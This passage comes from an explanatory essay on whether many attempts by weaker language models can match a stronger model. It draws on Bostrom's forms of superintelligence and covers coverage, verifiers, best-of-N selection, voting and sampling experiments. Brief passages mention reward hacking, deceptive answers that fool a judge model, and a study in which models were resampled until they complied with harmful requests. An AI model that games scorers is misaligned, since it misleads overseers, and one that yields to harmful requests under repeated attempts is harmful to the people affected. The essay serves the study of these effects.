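# Repeated sampling and multi-agent scaling in language models as evidence on numbers versus quality

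## Numbers, quality and what the experiments measure

Repeated sampling means drawing many independent answers to the same problem from one language model. In a multi-agent system, several instances of a model divide a task or exchange messages. Both methods use more computation without changing the model, whereas the older way to get better results is to train a better model. How far either method can make up for a model's weakness depends on how often it produces a good answer and whether anyone can recognize that answer.

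Carlini, Cheng and colleagues give an example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026). They ran a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, a thousand times to look for security holes in the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. They add that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of the whole search, which also turned up several dozen lesser findings, is a fairer figure.

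The runs were not exact repeats, since the researchers pointed each one at a different file. In the strict version of the case, the model gets the same question a thousand times and solves it once, so the operator has to find one right answer among 999 wrong ones. That is easy for security flaws of this type, because standard tools detect the fault when the program runs. There is no such tool for sorting a thousand drafts of a foreign policy.

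### Speed, numbers and quality

These experiments bear on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains. The third chapter describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. For example, a human mind emulated at ten thousand times normal speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly outstrips anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a margin like the one between humans and chimpanzees or dolphins.

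Bostrom thinks large numbers of lesser minds do well on problems that break into parts, where people can work on the parts in parallel and check each solution independently. His examples are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise. To show what numbers alone might do, he imagines a planet called MegaEarth with a million times Earth's population and the same communication technology. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

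He also writes that "in some domains, quantity is a poor substitute for quality," and doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could write a book as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He thinks the problems that larger numbers cannot solve have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be verified separately, and that they may require new kinds of understanding. He tentatively suggests that these problems include some art, some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs. These limits concern what each form can do directly, but he argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

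In the Proust example, the hacks might never write the book, or one of them might write it and nobody in the building might notice. In *Superintelligence 5*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that failure to notice good work is the real limit on human science. Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger population of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. He held that scientific activity grows with the number of scientists but recognition of good work does not. Others answered that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. One of them conceded that each explanation was broadly consistent with the facts. It is hard to choose between them from the historical record, because nobody can rerun the eighteenth century with more composers and better critics.

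With language models, an experimenter can come close to isolating the effect of numbers. Copies are cheap and identical, each starts from the same state, and none remembers what another tried, so the experimenter can raise the number of attempts from one to ten thousand and change nothing else. The experimenter can also hold the attempts fixed and change only the method of choosing among them.

These experiments can test only part of Bostrom's distinction. They compare weaker models with stronger ones, and the gap between two such models may be a poor guide to the gap he had in mind. Identical copies of a model also lack the variety among people that produces MegaEarth's geniuses, since they differ only through the randomness with which each picks its words. Their answers can share a misconception, and *MOOSE-Star* (2026), a study of training models for scientific discovery, points out that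 correlated samples can amount to fewer independent attempts than the number drawn.

### The terms

An invented examination of 100 mathematics problems, which a model may attempt a thousand times each, helps to keep the vocabulary apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the examination |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Asking the same model the same question many times, independently, and keeping all the answers | The model writes 1,000 solutions to problem 7 and sees none of the others while it writes |
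| Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | The share of problems the model solves when it gets one attempt | It solves 20 of the 100 problems: 20% |
| Coverage (pass@k) | The share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct | For 70 problems the 1,000 solutions include a correct one: 70% |
| Verifier | Any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer | A proof checker goes through the solutions and rejects those with a false step |
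| Selector | A method that picks one answer from many | A majority vote hands over the final number that occurs most often |
| Returned-answer accuracy | The share of problems for which the one answer finally handed over is correct | The vote is right on 35 problems: 35% |
| Multi-agent system | Several model instances that divide a task, exchange messages or check each other | One instance plans a proof, three work out its parts, a fifth looks for mistakes |

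Coverage measures what a user would get with a perfect verifier, one that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. It is therefore a ceiling, and the user may get much less. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of evidence on how to allocate computation, points out that a study may count a question as solved if any of 100 answers is right, but a product's users receive one answer. In the examination above, the selector picks the right answer on half of the 70 problems that have one among their samples. Emadi calls this share the conditional selection accuracy and wants studies to report it separately. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, an early systematic study of repeated sampling, made the same distinction between coverage and precision, the ability to identify correct samples in the collection.

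Repeated sampling and multi-agent systems both count as "numbers", but they work differently, and research on human groups has long distinguished between their counterparts. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, contrasts the wisdom of crowds with collective problem-solving. In a crowd, people make independent estimates and someone outside the group averages them or counts the votes. In collective problem-solving, members influence one another and the result emerges from their exchange. A majority vote over a thousand samples resembles the wisdom of crowds, while a team of agents resembles collective problem-solving.

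AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports a 2010 study that gave groups tasks such as visual puzzles, negotiation and checkers. Groups' performance across these tasks depended more on their members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence. Whether this carries over to copies of one model has to be tested, but the finding is a reason to expect results for agent teams to depend on how the team is organised, and to vary more than results for plain sampling.

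### Three claims

People who say that many attempts can substitute for a better model may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that at least one attempt is correct, that someone can identify a correct attempt, or that the whole system performs as well as a better model.

The claim that a correct answer will appear means little without a limit on the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. The monkeys in their title refer to the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce Shakespeare. The claim becomes testable when the limit is a number of attempts that someone could feasibly run. Coverage that keeps rising up to that limit supports the claim, while coverage that levels off with many problems unsolved counts against it.

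Repeated failure on a problem shows that a model's chance of solving it is small, but not that it is zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When the same model made another 128 attempts with the same method, it solved about 19% of the problems.

Returned-answer accuracy that rises with the number of attempts is evidence that correct answers can be picked out from the samples. If coverage rises but returned-answer accuracy does not, the model is producing correct answers to more problems, but the selection method is not returning them. This is a real risk because answers that appear only with heavy sampling are rare. Brown and colleagues found problems on which 1% of samples or fewer were correct. A majority vote returns the model's most common answer, so it will normally miss a correct answer that rare.

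A verifier that judges answers one at a time can do better, but it makes more errors as the number of attempts grows. If the model is right once in a thousand tries and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, then over a thousand tries it will accept about ten wrong answers along with the right one. The selector must also use only information that its eventual user will have. If an experimenter uses the answer key to pick the winning answer, the experiment still measures only coverage.

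The most ambitious claim, and the one that bears on Bostrom's distinction, is that the whole system equals a better model. To support it, a study would have to compare the answers that both systems return on the same tasks, with the same information, and count all the resources each uses, including those needed to build and run the selector. It would also have to report how many attempts the better model got. A weak model with 250 attempts may beat a strong one with a single attempt, as Brown and colleagues found on a set of software problems, but the strong model can also be given more attempts. Equal average scores would not be enough to establish the claim, because two systems can each solve 60% of a test while the better model solves problems that the weaker one never solves, and those may be the problems people wanted the better model for.

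Two of the distinctions in Emadi's review help in interpreting such comparisons. The first is between showing that a procedure improves with more attempts and showing that it beats the alternatives with equal resources, which takes a different experiment. The second is between how the tested arrangements perform and what the best possible arrangement would achieve, which no set of experiments can establish by itself. If a team of weak agents loses to one strong model, a better-organised team might still have won. Experiments therefore cannot directly prove Bostrom's strongest suggestion, that some problems would defeat a collective of ordinary minds however large. Repeated failure by well-designed teams, on tasks that a stronger model does alone, would make it more plausible.

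### How tasks are checked

How much of a gain in coverage reaches the user depends on how reliably the task's answers can be checked. The ranking below orders tasks from the most reliable check to the least, regardless of difficulty. An open research problem in mathematics can rank at the top and a short poem near the bottom.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Even a million attempts cause no trouble, because the program rejects each flawed one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 evaluation of AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, used formal verification for every solution. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and to understand the result. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the impact on mathematics depends on human experts understanding the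 ideas in the solutions.

Tasks with a test suite, a set of automated checks that software must pass, are on the next level. The tests show only whether the software behaves correctly in the cases they cover. They can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the problems in one software benchmark, the tests could give different verdicts on the same code. A model that gets hundreds of attempts also gets hundreds of chances to pass a bad test by luck. The fault detectors in the OpenBSD search also belong on this level, though any fault they report is real. If they report none, the program may still be faulty.

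When a problem has a short answer, such as the final number in a word problem, an examiner with the answer key can mark responses instantly and exactly. Someone who asks a model a new question has no key. A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning or luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guesser reaches nearly full coverage within a few dozen tries. To see how much luck explained their own results, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led a small model to correct answers on grade-school problems. More than 90% were sound, including most of those on problems the model seldom got right. The answer key was wrong for one problem.

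Proofs in ordinary prose, engineering designs, legal briefs and short stories are checked by expert opinion. Experts are slow and expensive, they disagree, and none of them will read a thousand drafts. In practice, a judge model, meaning a language model that scores or compares answers, has to narrow down the drafts first. Its errors then matter more than they would on an ordinary sample, because choosing the top score out of very many favours answers that score well but are worse. Emadi discusses this effect, usually called reward hacking. Some tasks can be given a more reliable check. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that a proof checker can take over. They also name creative writing as a task where the comparison between samples may stay subjective.

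Decisions whose outcomes become known only years later are at the bottom. Examples are choosing which line of research to fund, deciding how to conduct a long negotiation and judging what a new law will do. Much of Bostrom's "strategic cognition" is of this type. A model can write a thousand plans as easily as a thousand proofs, and a panel can rank them by how convincing they sound. But the results come long after the choice has been made, and they show only how well the plan that was carried out worked.

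## What probability theory predicts for many attempts

With a perfect verifier, one correct attempt is enough, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose that a model has probability p of solving a particular problem in a single attempt, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

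coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries (p = 0.001) has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 attempts and 99.995% with 10,000. A thousand attempts can still all fail because successes are unevenly spread. Some batches of a thousand contain two or three successes, and more than a third contain none. A 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p attempts, or 3,000 in this case.

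The same formula limits what anyone can conclude from repeated failure. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, its success rate p is probably below 0.0003, since a higher rate would produce that many straight failures less than 5% of the time. But p could still be 0.0001, which would produce them more than a third of the time.

### Why the average improves more slowly than each problem

On a single problem, each new attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance of failure therefore falls exponentially, and quickly unless p is tiny. If p is 0.5, it is about one in a thousand after ten attempts and one in a million after twenty. Coverage on a whole test improves much more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty.

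In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a sample of 128 competition mathematics problems. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would give coverage of 96%. Its actual success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. The extra attempts go mostly to problems it has already solved or is very unlikely to solve.

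Single-attempt accuracy is therefore a poor guide to coverage, and it can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each of half the problems in a test and no chance on the others, while model B has a 10% chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, A solves 25% of the test on average and B solves 10%. After twenty attempts per problem, B has covered about 88% of the test and A about 50%.

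Brown and colleagues had found that coverage often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by about the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponential progress on every problem could add up to this slower curve. (They work with the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the unsolved share once coverage is high.)

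How fast the unsolved share falls depends on how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across problems. After k attempts, a model has very probably solved the problems with p much larger than 1/k and very probably has not solved those with p much smaller. The unsolved share therefore roughly follows the share of problems with p below 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, averaging (1 − p)^k over all the problems gives an unsolved share of exactly 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially.

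Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general result. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1. When b = 0.5, a larger share of the problems is very hard, and cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

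They tested the explanation on two sets of data: attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get several companies' models to comply with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt would fail dropped exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The success rates across problems and requests mostly had the spread near zero that the explanation requires. The exception was a Llama model that complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no nearly impossible requests to slow the average improvement, so its average success rate improved faster than any power law, as the explanation predicts.

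So the power law depends on the collection of problems as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such power laws are common partly because test designers aim for a range of difficulty, and partly because neat curves interest researchers. An exponent fitted on one test may not hold on another. It is an especially weak guide to open research problems, because nobody knows how many of them have success rates of one in a million or one in a trillion.

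### When the chance is zero, or close to it

If a problem has p = 0, then (1 − p)^k equals 1 for every k, and coverage on that problem stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. If 10% of the problems on a test have p = 0, coverage on the test cannot exceed 90%. A small enough p has the same effect in practice, though an exact zero may be rare. If p is one in a trillion, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about one in a hundred million.

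Chances that small arise easily when a solution has many parts and all must be right in the same attempt. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete a ten-step proof about once in a thousand attempts, a twenty-step proof once in a million and a forty-step proof once in a trillion. Each added step doubles the number of attempts required. A better model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the forty-step proof in 1.5% of its attempts, so it needs about 68 on average.

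If someone can check each step before the model goes on to the next, the weaker model needs two tries per step on average, or 80 for the whole proof, while the better model needs about 44. The better model's advantage shrinks from a factor of more than ten billion to less than two. This arithmetic supports Bostrom's view of problems whose steps nobody can verify separately. Real proofs are less tidy, since a model may notice and repair a bad step, or have one idea that makes all the others easy.

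Another way to compensate for a tiny p is to give some of the attempts to a different model. Iyengar proves that this raises coverage only if the second model does better on the problems that the original model still fails. The second model's average score matters much less, and two models often fail the same problems.

### Resampling until a test passes

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes a test, and suppose that right answers always pass. An operator draws answers until one passes, and hands that one over. On any given attempt, the model produces a right answer with probability p, and it produces a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. All other answers fail the test, and the operator throws them away. The probability that the answer handed over is right is therefore

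p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that at least one will pass, but not the chance that a passing attempt is right.

A test with f = 0.01 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 100, but only once. If p = 0.01, the odds are 1 to 99 before the test and 100 to 99 after it, so the returned answer is right about 50% of the time. If p = 0.5, even odds become 100 to 1, and accuracy is about 99%. If p = 0.001, accuracy is only 9%.

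Iyengar extends the formula to an operator who has a limited number of attempts and may run out before anything passes. Write s for the chance that a single attempt passes, which is p + (1 − p)f. The chance of handing over a right answer within N attempts is then (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). For a problem with p = 0.001 and a test with f = 0.01, it gives the following:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one answer is right | Chance that the answer handed over is right |
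|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.1% |

Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 makes it almost certain that at least one answer is correct, but it does not make the person who asked the question more likely to receive a correct answer. A flawed test does much less damage when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows that, compared with a test that never accepts a wrong answer, a flawed test lowers the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the fraction of wrong answers the test accepts. A test that accepts one wrong answer in 10,000 therefore lowers the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points over ten attempts, but could lower it by up to ten points over a thousand.

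Tests also reject some right answers, but this is usually a smaller problem because the operator can draw more answers until a right one passes (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*). Drawing more answers doesn't solve the problem of false positives, which are wrong answers that pass, because it produces more of them too. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), accuracy under unlimited resampling converges to the verifier's precision, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct.

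This limits how far numbers can replace quality. If a strong model's single unchecked attempt is right more often than a weak model's answers that pass the test, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. In the example with p = 0.01 and f = 0.01, the weak model's accuracy levels off at 50%, so it cannot match a model that is right 60% of the time on the first try.

A better test can close the gap, however. The result depends only on the odds of a right answer divided by f, so making f a hundred times smaller has the same effect as multiplying the model's odds by a hundred. With f = 0.0001, the model that is right once in a hundred attempts also reaches 99%. With a proof checker, f is zero, so the limit disappears and more attempts can raise accuracy as far as coverage allows.

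The formula assumes f is the same for every problem, but with real models it varies. A model often makes the same plausible mistake in most of its attempts at a problem. If the test accepts that mistake, f is close to 1 on that problem, even if the test catches 99% of errors elsewhere.

Difficulty also varies across problems, which makes late successes less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues model a mixture in which 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. Their test passes all right answers and a quarter of wrong ones. They took these values from a small Llama model's results on a set of programming exercises. Their formulas imply that a program that passes at the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% when the first pass comes at the second attempt and 42% when it comes at the third. The rate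 falls because the tasks still without a passing program are mostly hard ones, even though the test is unchanged.

In such a mixture, stopping early can be better even if computation is free. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the operator should give up after two attempts. If the harm is ten times the good, the operator should not use the model at all.

### Choosing the highest score

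Many selectors give each answer a score instead of passing or failing it, and best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score. How much this helps depends on how closely the scores follow true quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out the case in which scores and quality together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with correlation ρ. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages,

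expected gain in quality = ρ × expected maximum of N draws

To prove this, we can write the quality of each answer as ρ times its score plus noise unrelated to the score. The selector uses only the scores, so the noise in the answer it picks averages zero. That answer's quality therefore averages ρ times the highest score.

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of draws. For a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. A selector with ρ = 0.5 choosing from 10,000 draws gets half that gain on average, or 1.93 standard deviations, which a perfect selector gets from about 23 draws. The weaker selector would need tens of trillions of draws to match a perfect selector's average gain from 10,000.

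Improving the selector can therefore take far fewer resources than drawing more answers. With ρ = 0.8, 100 draws give a gain of 2.01 standard deviations, which is slightly more than the gain from 10,000 draws with ρ = 0.5.

Reddy M and Karmakar also give a simpler rule for very large numbers of draws, under which N draws with an imperfect selector perform about as well as N^(ρ²) draws with a perfect one. For 10,000 draws at ρ = 0.5, the rule gives 10, less than half the exact figure. In their simulations, the rule's estimate of how many draws the weaker selector needed was 8 to 24 times the actual number.

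The assumption of a normal distribution is a larger problem than the shortcut. In an artificial programming task, a selector whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality achieved only 32% of a perfect selector's gain over 4,096 draws. When language models judged real programs, their scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with quality, but they achieved 74% of the possible gain over 32 draws. Ordinary correlation takes in all the answers, whereas best-of-N depends on the top of the ranking, so a judge that grades mediocre answers badly may still recognise the best one. Reddy M and Karmakar got much better predictions for the language models by using a correlation based on ranks, which gave a median error of about 4%.

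Under the normal model, extra draws always help a little as long as ρ is positive, but experiments with learned scores have sometimes found that quality falls after a certain number of draws. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can happen when answers are simply right or wrong. They compare the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one, since best-of-N selects whichever scores higher. If right answers score better on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the selected answer tends to be right when there are few draws. With enough draws, some wrong answer gets an extreme score and is selected instead.

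For normally distributed scores, wrong answers catch up after an estimated exp(d² / 2v²) draws, where d is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers and v is the difference between their standard deviations. Suppose right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average one point higher than wrong answers' scores. Wrong answers then catch up after around 3,000 draws if their standard deviation is 1.25, but after only around seven if it is 1.5. These figures are rough, but they show how much the result depends on the difference between the standard deviations, which nobody can measure without knowing which answers are right.

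Even when more attempts eventually lead to a right answer being selected, the failure rate may fall slowly. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores it falls roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect verifier it falls exponentially on each problem.

### Majority votes

Voting requires only that the answers can be compared with one another, without a test or scores. The classical result about voting is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of voters who choose between two options. If the voters decide independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

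With voters who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the theorem predicts the reverse, and the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% with 101. Adding voters makes the group's vote more likely to match what its typical member believes.

The size of a majority is also evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. With ties settled by a coin toss, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6. Under these assumptions, only the difference in votes matters, so a vote of 501 to 499 would be no stronger evidence than a vote of 8 to 6.

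When a single model votes on its own samples, the votes on any one question are independent because each sample starts afresh, but the chance of being right differs from question to question. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of being right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A single attempt is right 62% of the time on average. A large vote almost always gets the first group right and the second group wrong, so its accuracy approaches 60%, slightly worse than a single attempt. Applying the theorem to the 62% average would wrongly predict that a large vote is nearly always right. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it is the most common, even without a majority.

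Over the whole set of questions, these votes look correlated: if one sample is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Different models can have correlated errors as well, because they share training data, methods and blind spots. A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss. If any two votes have correlation r, then n votes average out errors only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

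independent votes. The formula follows from comparing variances. The share of right votes among n independent voters has variance p(1 − p)/n, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters are worth about ten. In the example of the yes-or-no questions r is about 0.5, so no number of samples is worth more than two independent votes.

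*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate how often a majority will be right. For a thousand voters who are each right 60% of the time, the approximation gives near certainty if they are independent and about 74% if r = 0.1. It is inexact because it uses the amount of correlation but ignores its pattern. For the yes-or-no questions, it gives 64%, while the true limit is 60%.

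*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives the error that remains in an infinitely large committee. In its mathematical model, each vote depends on a factor shared by all members and a factor specific to that member. Adding members averages out the individual factors but not the shared one. If each member is right 80% of the time and their underlying judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the majority of an infinite committee is still wrong about 12% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. Repeated judgements from the same AI model were nearly identical, so combining them in a committee gains very little.

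The same limits apply when an operator asks a judge model several times whether an answer is right and takes the majority verdict. Iyengar shows that, when there are many answers to choose from, majority voting makes the chosen answer less likely to be right if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts each of these with probability 0.9. Of the wrong answers, 30% are deceptive, and the judge accepts each of these with probability 0.7 and each of the rest with probability 0.02. With one verdict per answer, 80% of the accepted answers are right. With the majority of a very large number of verdicts, the judge accepts every right answer and every deceptive one, and the share falls to 77%.

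## Experiments comparing many attempts with a better model

The formulas for coverage use success rates, which can only be measured by experiment. In 2024 Brown and colleagues gave cheap models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and compared the results with a single attempt by a stronger model. All the models are now well out of date, but the study shows what repeated sampling alone can achieve and what it costs.

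### Weak models with thousands of attempts

The study used five sets of problems, and three of them come with an automatic check.

| Test | Problems | How the experimenters knew an answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 grade-school word problems | Answer key |
| MATH | 128 harder mathematics problems | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 problems from MATH, restated in Lean | Proof checker |
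| CodeContests | 140 competitive programming problems | Hidden test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 reported faults ("issues") in real software projects | The projects' test suites |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a larger version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, an attempt is a whole session in which the model searches a project's code and edits a file. For this set, the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which can take in longer texts, and stopped at 250 attempts per issue.

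OpenAI's GPT-4o beat all three models on every task when each had one attempt, but all three overtook its single-attempt score when given enough attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt result was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A comparison of 250 attempts with one is hard to interpret, so comparing prices is more useful. For the price comparison, Brown and colleagues gave every model the same set of tools.

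| Model | Price per attempt | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | $0.0072 | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | $0.13 | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts by the weak model solved more issues than one attempt by either strong model, at less than a third of the cost. The saving depends on making only a few attempts and on a large price gap. One attempt by GPT-4o cost 18 times as much as one by the weak model. At the same price per attempt, running the weak model 250 times on all 300 issues would cost $540, about ten times the cost of Claude's single attempts.

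The table doesn't show how much a second attempt would have raised the stronger models' scores. It also counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a newly reported bug often has no test for it yet, and would have to choose among the five attempts some other way.

Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama models using equal amounts of computation. The small model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the large model was almost always better on CodeContests. So even with a perfect verifier, whether it is better to use more attempts or a bigger model depends on the task.

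### How many attempts a better model is worth

Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between coverage c and the number of attempts k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Both a and b are negative. With one attempt, c = exp(a), so a is the logarithm of single-attempt accuracy. The exponent b controls how fast coverage approaches 100% as attempts are added.

A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite scores (15.9% for one attempt, 56% for 250) has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. For five attempts it gives 27%, fairly close to the 29.6% in the price comparison. For 90% coverage it gives nearly 900,000 attempts per issue, which would cost about $6,300 at DeepSeek's price. That last extrapolation is unreliable, because some of the measured curves, most clearly on MiniF2F-MATH, fit the formula badly, and the shape depends on how difficulty varies across the problems in the test.

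When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against attempts on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family traced similar curves, shifted sideways. This means that, within a family, a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a better model's attempts to reach the same coverage. For example, if a large model reaches 30% coverage with 10 attempts and a smaller one in the same family needs 200, the smaller model will also need about 20 times as many attempts to reach 60%.

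However, repeated sampling helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. Eight Pythia models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. Each model failed 1.4 million times, which implies an average success rate below about two in a million. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw less code in training. If so, better training data helped more than any practical number of extra attempts would have.

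### Correct answers that no selector found

On GSM8K and MATH, a user without the answer key needs a way to choose among the samples. Brown and colleagues tried taking a majority vote, picking the answer with the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the most improved method for selecting a final answer rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. In a set of 128 problems, the extra 9,900 samples per problem gave about 20 more problems a correct sample, but the method answered only about one more problem correctly. Among problems with at least one correct sample, the share it answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%.

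All three methods stopped improving at around 100 samples. This is expected for majority voting, which misses rare answers. The reward model scored each answer separately, so it could in principle have picked out a rare one, but it did no better. This result concerns one reward model from 2024, and later work has tried stronger selectors.

Some of the coverage may also have come from lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even by 2024 standards, answered 0.27% of MATH problems correctly with one attempt and covered 57% of them with 10,000. The answers to these problems are short, and many are small whole numbers. A model that writes the right number by accident once in 5,000 attempts on average has an 86% chance of writing it at least once in 10,000. Guessing might also help explain why Pythia did so well on MATH but solved nothing on CodeContests, where a guess has to be a working program.

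Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of reasoning by hand, but these came from a far better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answering the easier GSM8K questions, so they don't show whether Pythia's correct answers came from sound reasoning. Only 15 came from problems the model got right less than 10% of the time. Of those 15, 11 were sound, one was faulty, and three belonged to the problem with a wrong answer key. Nobody in the study read Pythia's solutions to MATH problems, so the 57% is better understood as the share of problems whose answer Pythia can produce than as the share it can solve.

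### Newer models against older ones

In the 2024 experiments, models made each attempt without information from the others and without feedback on whether the answer was right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compared three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026.

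Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), depending on the test. When an attempt grew too long for the model to take in, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. The model could submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the attempts it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it also received a verdict on whether the answer was right. Attempts with a verdict ended after a correct answer. Each model made five attempts per task under each condition. The researchers added earlier data from 71 computer security exercises, covering some of the same models.

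To find out what had improved between generations, they separated three measures:

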